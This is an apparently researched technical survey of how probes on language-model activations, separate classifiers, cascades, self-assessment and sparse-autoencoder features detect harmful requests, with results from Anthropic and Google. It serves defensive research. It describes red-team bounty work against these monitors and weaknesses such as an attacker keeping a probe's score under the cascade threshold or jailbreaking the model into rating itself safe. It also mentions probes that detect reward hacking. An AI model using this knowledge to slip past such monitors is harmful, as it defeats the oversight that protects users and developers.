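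CE is the cross-entropy penalty, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1. A very large τ would weight all positions equally, and a τ near 0 would count only the highest-scoring position.

Take an exchange with 100 windows, of which 90 score −4 and 10 score +4. The loss depends on the label and the weighting as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
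|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 0.42 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has correctly given high scores to the harmful part and low scores to the rest. Equal weighting penalises it heavily for those low scores, whereas softmax weighting almost ignores them. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high windows are false alarms, any one of which would have stopped the answer. Softmax weighting penalises these false alarms most heavily. Weighting by the size of the logit regardless of its sign would not work as well, because in a harmful exchange it would penalise the probe for scoring the opening paragraph as clearly harmless.

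The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The attack success rate was highest with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting, lower with either one, and lowest with both. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer ones did worse.

They also tried two losses that more directly match how a running classifier works. One used the highest probability reached so far as the prediction at each position. This loss can be hard to train with because only the highest-scoring position affects the weights. The other started with the ordinary probabilities and gradually shifted to the running maximum. Both did worse than softmax weighting with smoothing.

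These results come from exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so they don't show that 16-token smoothing is enough for texts 45 times as long. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer. The final score is effectively the highest score during the exchange, so longer answers, like longer prompts, give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Looking for more than one suspicious window

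The softmax-weighted loss gives the most weight to the most suspicious window, which may look suspicious only because it contains a frightening word. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. He et al. argue that the training objective partly causes such false alarms, because they persisted even when the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text.

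Their alternative keeps the 16-token windows but averages the K highest-scoring ones during training:

z_seq = (z̄₍₁₎ + z̄₍₂₎ + … + z̄₍K₎)/K

Here z̄₍₁₎ is the highest window score, z̄₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. The loss is the cross-entropy between the exchange's label and sigmoid(z_seq). It is low for a harmful exchange only if several windows score high, and for a harmless one only if even the highest-scoring windows score low. K = 8 worked better than 4 or 16.

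For harmless exchanges only, He and colleagues added a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = Σ_t p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t

The weight p_t = sigmoid(z̄_t/2) is larger for more suspicious windows, and μ is the average of the window scores using these weights. An isolated spike raises the penalty because it is far from μ and has a large weight. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the probes worse, probably because most of the text in a harmful exchange is harmless and the harmful part should stand out.

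The formulas don't guarantee that the probe needs consistent evidence from several regions of a text, although He and colleagues describe it that way. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight highest-scoring windows can all come from one passage. In the earlier example, the harmful passage alone gives z_seq = +5.0. The penalty also doesn't depend on the order of the windows, so it favours similar scores but not a continuous stretch of evidence.

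The table shows the modified AUROC, in percent, for probes trained in different ways.

| Training method | Biology: Llama / Qwen / Gemma | Chemistry: Llama / Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention | 56.5 / 55.2 / 73.2 | 70.1 / 68.0 / 72.4 |
| Softmax-weighted loss on 16-token windows | 65.4 / 60.9 / 70.5 | 78.9 / 73.5 / 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 / 77.7 / 82.9 | 81.0 / 75.5 / 77.6 |
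| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 82.2 / 80.5 / 84.6 | 81.7 / 76.2 / 78.1 |

The biology examples are exchanges, while the chemistry probes were trained on single synthetic questions. Averaging eight windows helped in every case, and the penalty improved results a little further. The gains in chemistry were small, and on Llama they were about as large as the variation between training runs.

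The large gains in biology came mostly from one of two test sets. On red-team attacks mixed with ordinary WildChat conversations, the Gemma probe improved by only one point over the softmax-weighted loss. Since it improved by 14 points on average across the two sets, it must have improved by about 27 on the other, an in-house collection of biology conversations. This is consistent with the new objective helping most when harmless users discuss the same subjects as attackers. But He and colleagues report their comparisons of settings on the test sets, so the reported gains may be somewhat inflated.

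One test for reliance on keywords put 64 alarming biological terms into 448 plainly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the usual biology tests. Probes trained with the new objective beat those trained with the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but they still gave false alarms when users wanted tips for a computer game about spreading a disease.

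The method had little advantage on general high-stakes conversations, where it beat the softmax-weighted loss by about one point or less, and simpler methods such as the mean often did better on individual test sets. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, so a harmful passage was less likely to be lost among harmless text.

### Does a more complex classifier help?

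All these methods can use a linear score for each token, which could be replaced with something more powerful, such as a small network. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probes that started with a small network had most of the lowest errors, but they also combined the token scores differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

Kramár and colleagues may also have trained their linear probe poorly. In a separate test on public datasets covering subjects such as ethical judgements and news topics, it had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier research reached about 0.95 with the same language model. The researchers attribute the difference to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Their attention probe reached about 0.98, so its advantage over a well-trained linear classifier was probably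 closer to 0.03 than to 0.17.

He and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their version of the rolling-mean attention probe included a two-layer network, yet it did worse than a linear probe with the softmax-weighted loss in five of the six comparisons in the table above. In their tests, how a probe learned to combine its scores mattered more than how complex each score was.

Google's researchers also automated the search for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 probe designs. Early in the search, it rediscovered MultiMax with learned weights for the heads. The best final design used both the highest and the lowest value of each head and added several terms to its loss. Its weighted error was 2.5%, not significantly different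 from the 2.6% of the rolling-mean attention probe that people had designed. The search used some long prompts to score its candidates.

Another way to add complexity is to let features interact. A linear probe gives each feature a fixed weight, whatever the values of the others. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of features, so that one feature can count for more when another is also high. With 4,096 features there are about 8.4 million different pairs (including each feature paired with itself), so they use a compressed form:

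s = b + w·x + Σ_r λ_r (u_r·x)² + Σ_r μ_r (v_r·x)³ + …

Here x is the average of the activations over the prompt's tokens. The u_r and v_r are learned directions, and the λ_r and μ_r are learned weights. Squaring u_r·x multiplies every pair of features together, but the probe learns only one number per feature for each direction.

The researchers first train an ordinary linear probe. They freeze it, train the squared terms to improve on it, freeze those, and then do the same with the cubed terms. A developer can stop after any number of terms and still have a working classifier. The classifier can also vary the number of terms by prompt. If the linear part gives a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, the classifier returns it immediately, and it computes later terms only when the result is still uncertain.

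On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks, the polynomial probes matched or beat small neural networks with the same number of parameters. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% over linear probes and up to 6% over the neural networks. These are the largest gains, for certain models and categories of harm, and typical gains are smaller. The polynomial probes also still rely on the mean over tokens, which dilutes short harmful passages. If a harmful request takes up 16 of 1,000 tokens, it contributes only 1.6% of x, and the extra terms must detect it from that small contribution.

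Extra complexity may matter less once someone has reduced the activations to a few informative features. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, do this for prompts. At each layer, they find a direction that separates harmful from harmless training prompts:

v ∝ S⁻¹(average of the harmful prompts − average of the harmless prompts)

The matrix S measures how much prompts with the same label vary, so the formula gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. This weighting improved F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the plain difference between averages. The next step is to measure how closely the last token's activations align with v at every layer. Seven numbers summarise the resulting curve, including its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first passes a set level.

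A network with 288 parameters classifies the seven numbers. Mohammad and Bayazıt state that logistic regression came within 1.0 F1 point of it and that larger networks brought no significant improvement. Their summaries warrant some caution, because the researchers also state that their method beat four classifiers on jailbreaks with every language model they tried, but their results show this for only one of the four classifiers. Even if the claim about logistic regression holds, it applies to seven features that the researchers designed to separate the classes, so a classifier that starts from thousands of raw activations may still gain from modelling how they interact.

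## How do probes compare with separate classifiers in accuracy and cost?

A probe on a large language model can detect harm about as well as a small separate classifier, at a tiny fraction of the cost. In most tests, though, the best separate classifiers are more accurate. Developers therefore often combine the two in a cascade, where a probe scores every text and a separate classifier checks only the few with suspicious or uncertain scores. Anthropic's cascade sent 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage and cost about one-fortieth as much as running an earlier separate classifier on everything.

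### What each one costs to run

A separate classifier has to process the whole text with its own network. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with a linear probe on a larger model that has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, which is about 21,000 times fewer than the classifier needs.

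Larger classifiers cost more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

Probes also save time. Khatri and colleagues built a probe that took less than a millisecond, while the language model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. They cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for guard models. A probe can score an answer while the language model is generating it, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one extra pass through its own network.

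A developer gets the full savings only by building the probe into the software that runs the language model. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that keeps no second model in memory and stores a single vector, which has 4,096 numbers for an eight-billion-parameter model. But the researchers ran the monitor as a separate step that put the whole conversation through the agent's network again, so their timings are an upper limit on how long a built-in version would take.

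### Who tested what

The main comparisons used very different data, and Anthropic and Google tested systems they had built themselves.

| Study | Text classified | Harmful or high-stakes test examples | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Prompts | Synthetic prompts about biological weapons, and red-team prompts | Anthropic, on its own models |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Prompts and conversations | Public datasets, labelled by GPT-4o | Outside researchers, on Meta's Llama |
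| Khatri and colleagues | Prompts, and responses in one benchmark | Public benchmarks | Outside researchers, on Meta's Llama |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Exchanges | About 7,000 red-team exchanges, then new red-teaming of whole systems | Anthropic, on its own models |
| Kramár and colleagues | Prompts | Requests for help with cyberattacks, written by experts or generated | Google, on its own models |

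Kramár and colleagues took some of their harmless examples from real user prompts. Among these studies, only *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results from running complete systems on live traffic. Those results cover cost and refusals but not recall.

### Anthropic's first comparison

Cunningham and colleagues measured how large a separate classifier has to be to match one that reuses the guarded model's computation. They trained every classifier on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The separate classifiers came in five sizes, the largest as big as the guarded model. The test included about 4,000 generated harmful prompts and 2,500 that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers.

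The table ranks the lower-compute designs by the modified AUROC, which emphasises low false positive rates. It gives each design's compute as a share of the compute needed to run the guarded model. The compute figures for the probes on existing activations and for the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

| Classifier | Cost | Separate classifier with similar performance |
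|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | The one that costs 25% |
| Linear probe, moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the one that costs 0.6% |

For the third design, the researchers appended a question asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the activations at the end of that question. This probe did no better than the moving average, which needs no extra text.

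Retraining one layer was almost as good as retraining the entire model, and retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. On data like the training set, these partly retrained classifiers had losses as high as those of much smaller models, but they did far better on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the large network's features generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. This is consistent with the image studies, in which frozen features had their biggest advantage on unfamiliar data.

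The comparison may favour reuse for two reasons. The researchers note that longer training could have improved the small classifiers. The red-teamers were also attacking other classifiers, so the test does not show how well a probe works against people trying to fool it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is manipulating.

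### Tests on public data

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar ranking for high-stakes interactions. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike its synthetic training set. The probe beat separate classifiers with one billion parameters and two larger models that the researchers only prompted, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but it lost to prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

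Larger classifiers did not always rank higher. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters beat the probe, but a fine-tuned Gemma with 12 billion did not, possibly because the researchers had not found good training settings for it. The ranking also depended on the measure. Even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which had a lower AUROC than the probe, caught more high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

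The probe improved when its training data included as few as 32 examples from the same sources as the test data. With more of these examples, its AUROC surpassed that of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so those models might have improved as much or more.

Khatri and colleagues tested their six-layer probe on three public benchmarks and compared its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with published results for guard models.

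| Classifier | Parameters | BeaverTails (responses) | AEGIS 2.0 (prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 million | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| LlamaGuard2 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 76.8% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 8 billion | – | 77.3% |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 86.7% | – |
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 89.9% | – |

On the third benchmark, WildJailbreak, the probe reached 99.1%, but this doesn't measure its performance on jailbreaks, because the test used only the benchmark's plainly worded prompts and left out the adversarial ones.

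The table allows only a loose comparison between the probe and the guard models, although the probe looks competitive. Khatri and colleagues copied the guard models' scores from two other papers. They also trained their probe on data from the same benchmarks they tested it on, so it could learn each benchmark's definition of harm, which may differ from the guard models' definitions.

F1 also doesn't show the false positive rate. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 81.4%. If half the test prompts were harmless, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. That would be far too many for a system that blocks answers, though it might be acceptable for one that only selects prompts for a second check.

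### Tests on weapons and cyberattacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most favourable result for a linear probe. Its all-layer probe let through about 1.4% of red-team attempts to get information about weapons. It did better than a small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as one three times its size, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. All three refused the same share of WildChat conversations.

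This probe seems stronger than the one Cunningham and colleagues tested a year earlier. It read every layer and was trained with smoothing and softmax weighting. But the two studies also classified different text and used different models and test data, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from better probe design.

Google's results are more mixed. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe, the rolling-mean attention probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three Gemini 2.5 models that they prompted to classify the same text. The table gives error rates on prompts alone.

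| Error | Probe | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
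| Attacks reworded by a language model missed | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error, all tests | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The probe did best on very long prompts and known jailbreaks, while Flash did best when an attack developed over several turns or a language model had reworded it. Overall, the probe beat Flash-Lite and came close to Flash and Pro. The paper states in one passage that a variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results that variant has a weighted error of 2.5%, worse than Flash and Pro. The error bars are too wide to show a reliable difference in either direction.

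The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run, but it learned from labelled examples of attacks, while the Gemini models received only instructions. The researchers tried eight other prompts without significant improvement, but they did not fine-tune a Gemini model on the same labels. Their results therefore show that a probe can replace a prompted classifier of similar accuracy, but they do not show whether it would match a fine-tuned one.

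### Why the two make different errors

Two classifiers with the same error rate can miss different attacks, so combining them can work better than using either one alone. To measure how much classifiers differed, *Constitutional Classifiers++* ranked the red-team exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings were to each other.

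A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two classifiers' scores contain random errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of the two scores then has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), averaging does not reduce the variance. With ρ = 0.8, the variance falls by 10%, and with ρ = 0.4 it falls by 30%. A weaker classifier can therefore be the better choice to include in the average if its errors are more independent.

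Consistent with this account, averaging the probe's logits with those of the Haiku 4.5 classifier let far fewer attacks through than either did alone, while averaging the logits of the two separate classifiers helped only modestly and cost more. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. McKenzie and colleagues also improved their results by averaging their probe's scores with those of a less accurate one-billion-parameter classifier.

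The cause of the difference is less clear. The probe and the separate classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so training data alone probably doesn't explain it. One plausible reason is that the probe uses features from a different, larger network. Another is that a linear classifier cannot learn some patterns that a fully fine-tuned network can, including misleading ones. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

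### How a cascade divides the work

In a cascade, a false alarm from the probe costs some computation but does not block the user. The developer can therefore set a low threshold, which lets the probe catch more harmful text than it could if it had to make the final decision. The researchers used three rules to decide which texts the expensive classifier should read:

- **Suspicious texts.** *Constitutional Classifiers++* sends an exchange to the second stage if the probe's score exceeds a threshold, then combines both scores.
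- **Uncertain texts.** Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The probe decides if the score is below the lower one or above the higher one, and the language model decides the cases in between.
- **Texts near the median.** McKenzie and colleagues sent a fixed share of texts, those with scores closest to the median, and averaged the two scores.

The last rule suits test sets in which half the examples are high-stakes, because the median score then lies near the boundary between the classes. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless text. The rule would then send many routine texts to the expensive classifier and leave out some of the most uncertain ones.

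If the first stage costs c₁ per text, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of texts reaches the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

With a probe, c₁ is close to zero, so total compute depends almost entirely on f. Cunningham and colleagues used a second stage as large as the guarded model and cut its compute use by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe did better when the total compute budget was below 5% of what the large model uses, because the retrained layer alone takes most of that.

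McKenzie and colleagues saved less computation. A cascade that ran the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of texts performed as well as running that model on every text. No cascade beat their strongest classifier, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but some came close with much less computation.

For cyberattack prompts, Kramár and colleagues obtained their lowest error by sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash alone also had a lower error. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every budget, even without counting the cost of the text Pro generates while reasoning. However, the researchers chose the best operating points using the test results, and most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

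A cascade can also be more accurate than its second stage alone because the first stage removes some false alarms. But the cascade can miss attacks that the second stage would have caught. Under Anthropic's rule, the stronger classifier does not run if an attacker keeps the probe's score below the threshold.

### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four systems, each of which Anthropic tested on live traffic and with red-teamers. The first uses one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The second, the exchange classifier, replaces both with a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5. The third is a cascade of two separate classifiers, and the fourth replaces the first classifier in that cascade with a linear probe.

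| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

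In the final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second stage were therefore flagged.

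The final system cost about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this. The cascade without a probe was already 5.4 times cheaper, largely because Anthropic had switched to newer models and made its software more efficient. Its first classifier cost about a third as much as its second and processed all traffic, while the second processed about 10%. The average cost per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier. With a probe, the first stage costs almost nothing and the total falls to 0.055. That is about eight times less, which matches the saving Anthropic reports between the two cascades.

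The paper also reports a 100-fold saving on its test dataset compared with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything, but sending 5.5% of live traffic to that classifier implies a saving of about 18-fold.

The probe did not reduce refusals. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its original system. But a more recent version of the original system refused only 0.073% of exchanges, and the two systems between that version and the final one refused less than the final one. These three systems differ from the final one by only one or two exchanges in 10,000, and the measurements cover different periods.

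### How strong is the red-team evidence?

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers for general methods of getting answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, according to a language model grader. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after about 30 hours of work. None found a method that worked on all eight questions.

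The final system has the lowest rate of discoveries per attempt, but one discovery is too few to rank it reliably. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the single exchange classifier's rate, they would produce 1.75 on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which understates the uncertainty because red-teamers learn from failures and submit many versions of the same idea.

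Between the tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and began giving participants sample questions with grading criteria. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Some of these changes should have made red-teaming more effective, which would favour the final system, but their combined effect is unknown.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results therefore support the claim that Anthropic made its system much cheaper to run with no visible loss of robustness, but they do not establish that the probe made the system more robust.

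### Monitors introduced later in 2026

Google used its findings to deploy probes against cyberattacks in Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues give no results from live traffic. Other developers have built probes for misconduct by the language model itself. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating at a task instead of completing it. Goodfire says the probes are efficient enough to monitor models in real time.

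Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one of them flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the classifiers as "separate AI systems", which does not settle whether any of them uses a probe. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a false alarm in which the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, though the same question later got a normal answer.

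Since June, Anthropic has also used a method that reuses the guarded model's computation without a probe. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works:

1. Claude answers the user.
2. The system adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, to assess the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a brief assessment. It covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this conclusion.

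The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude has to process only the instruction and generate a few more tokens. The probe with an added question in Cunningham and colleagues' study worked in much the same way, except that it read the activations after the question instead of having the model generate an answer.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed are not counted as errors, and the true recall could be lower.

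A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking answers. On mostly harmless traffic, it would produce about 20 times as many flags as the probe cascade, whose total flag rate is 0.05%. Anthropic can accept this because self-assessment doesn't block answers. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it only marks conversations for later review, and that Anthropic still relies on its real-time classifiers to stop harmful answers.

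Self-assessment is cheap to run, but probably not cheaper than the probe cascade. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That 24% is close to the published overhead of the original Constitutional Classifiers, which predate Anthropic's cascades. If the oldest system in the table above has a similar overhead, the cascade with a probe adds about 0.8%.

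The main advantage of self-assessment is breadth, since Claude can name many kinds of harm and give a reason, while a probe trained on weapons gives a score for weapons. Prothom Alo reports that Claude detected 90% of fraud and cyberattack cases even when researchers left such examples out of the training data. In August, the system also found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse involving a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

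Self-assessment shares a weakness with probes, since both depend on the model an attacker is trying to manipulate. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer a harmful request may also get it to rate the conversation as safe. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm when users try to evade it.

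## Do sparse autoencoder features make a better classifier?

The probes described so far take a language model's activations as input directly. A developer can also pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to represent them as a few active features out of many thousands, and train the classifier on those features. Classifiers trained on sparse features have outperformed simple probes on some safety tasks, but they have rarely outperformed well-built probes and often do worse when the test data differ from the training data.

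Activations resemble the rotated tables of Grinsztajn and colleagues, in which every column mixes many properties. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. Its features are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain evidence of harm that the activations lack.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder, a developer runs a language model on ordinary text and records the activations at one layer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used 136 billion tokens of text to train one with 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The autoencoder processes each token's activation vector x separately. In the design that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use, there are four steps:

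1. The encoder gives each of m features a score, a = W(x − c) + b. Each row of the matrix W belongs to one feature, b holds one constant per feature, and c is roughly the average activation vector. The number of features m is larger than the number of activations, here by a factor of four.
2. The sparsity constraint removes most of the scores. The autoencoder keeps the k largest positive scores, typically 64, and sets the rest to zero. The result is z, the vector of sparse features.
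3. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = c + z₁u₁ + … + z_m u_m. Each u_i is the direction of one feature, a vector of the same length as x.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let k be 1, let b and c be zero, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. The activations (3, 4) give the scores 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the activations perfectly. The activations (3, 1) give the scores 3, 1 and 2.6, so the autoencoder keeps the 3 and returns (3, 0). A token with activations (3, 0) gets the same sparse features.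 If harmful and harmless texts differed only in the small second activation, a classifier on the sparse features could not tell them apart, but a linear probe on the activations could.

Some other designs enforce sparsity by keeping only the scores above a threshold. Others add β(|z₁| + … + |z_m|) to the loss, which penalizes large or numerous features. In all of these designs, the loss has no term for harm, so a feature that tracks harm will appear only if it helps reconstruct activations.

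### Choosing a few features with a penalty

An autoencoder may have 131,000 features at a layer, while the developer may have a few hundred labeled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of features before training a classifier. They average each feature over the positive examples and over the negative ones, then keep the 16 or 128 features whose two averages differ most.

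They then fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which minimises

Σ CE(y, p) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy over the training examples, the w's are the classifier's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the cross-entropy by more than λ per unit. With λ = 0.5, a feature that would reduce the cross-entropy by 2 per unit gets a nonzero weight, and one that would reduce it by 0.3 does not. The more common L2 penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), adds almost nothing for weights near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero.

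How the features are selected seems to matter little. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared selection by difference in averages with selection by an L1 penalty and found that they worked about equally well.

### Evidence for sparse features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report the clearest advantage for sparse autoencoder features. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, on three tasks: detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts, and toxic texts in several languages. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted logistic regression to the full list of ones and zeros.

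This classifier had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) above 0.8. It generally beat both logistic regression on the last token's activations and a classifier based on word counts. On toxic texts, the sparse features scored 0.85 to 0.90 across training set sizes, and the raw activations scored 0.80 to 0.85. When tested on other languages, a classifier trained on English had an F1 score 15% to 20% lower than one trained on the language itself.

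The size of the advantage depends on how one summarises the results. Across languages and layers, the full set of sparse features reached the highest scores but varied the most, while sets of 10 to 50 features had a better average. More importantly, the sparse features covered every token and the competing probe used only the last one, so sparsity may have had little to do with the difference.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for the Qwen language models, comes with an even simpler classifier for toxic texts. Its developers did not train any weights on the labels. For each feature, they calculated

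Δ = share of toxic texts where the feature is active − share of clean texts where it is active

and selected up to ten features with the highest Δ at a layer. The rule flags a text if any of the selected features is active on any token. The developers chose the features on 4,000 texts per language and tested the rule on 1,000 others, half of them toxic, in each of 13 languages.

In English, the F1 score exceeded 0.90 with language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. One or two features did almost as well as ten. The features chosen in English also worked well in Russian and French, but clearly less well in Arabic and Chinese, and least well in Amharic. The larger model did better and more consistently. Choosing features with a tenth of the labelled texts preserved about 99% of the average performance across languages.

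The rule is easy to build once someone has trained the autoencoder, but it is crude. If precision and recall are both 90% on the balanced test, the rule flags 50 of the 500 clean texts. Adding features can only increase the number of texts it flags, toxic or clean. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a linear probe trained on the same labels. Gallifant and colleagues used the same collection of toxic texts and reached an F1 above 0.99 in English by training weights for all the sparse features. This suggests that the simple rule is less accurate, although they used different language models and test examples.

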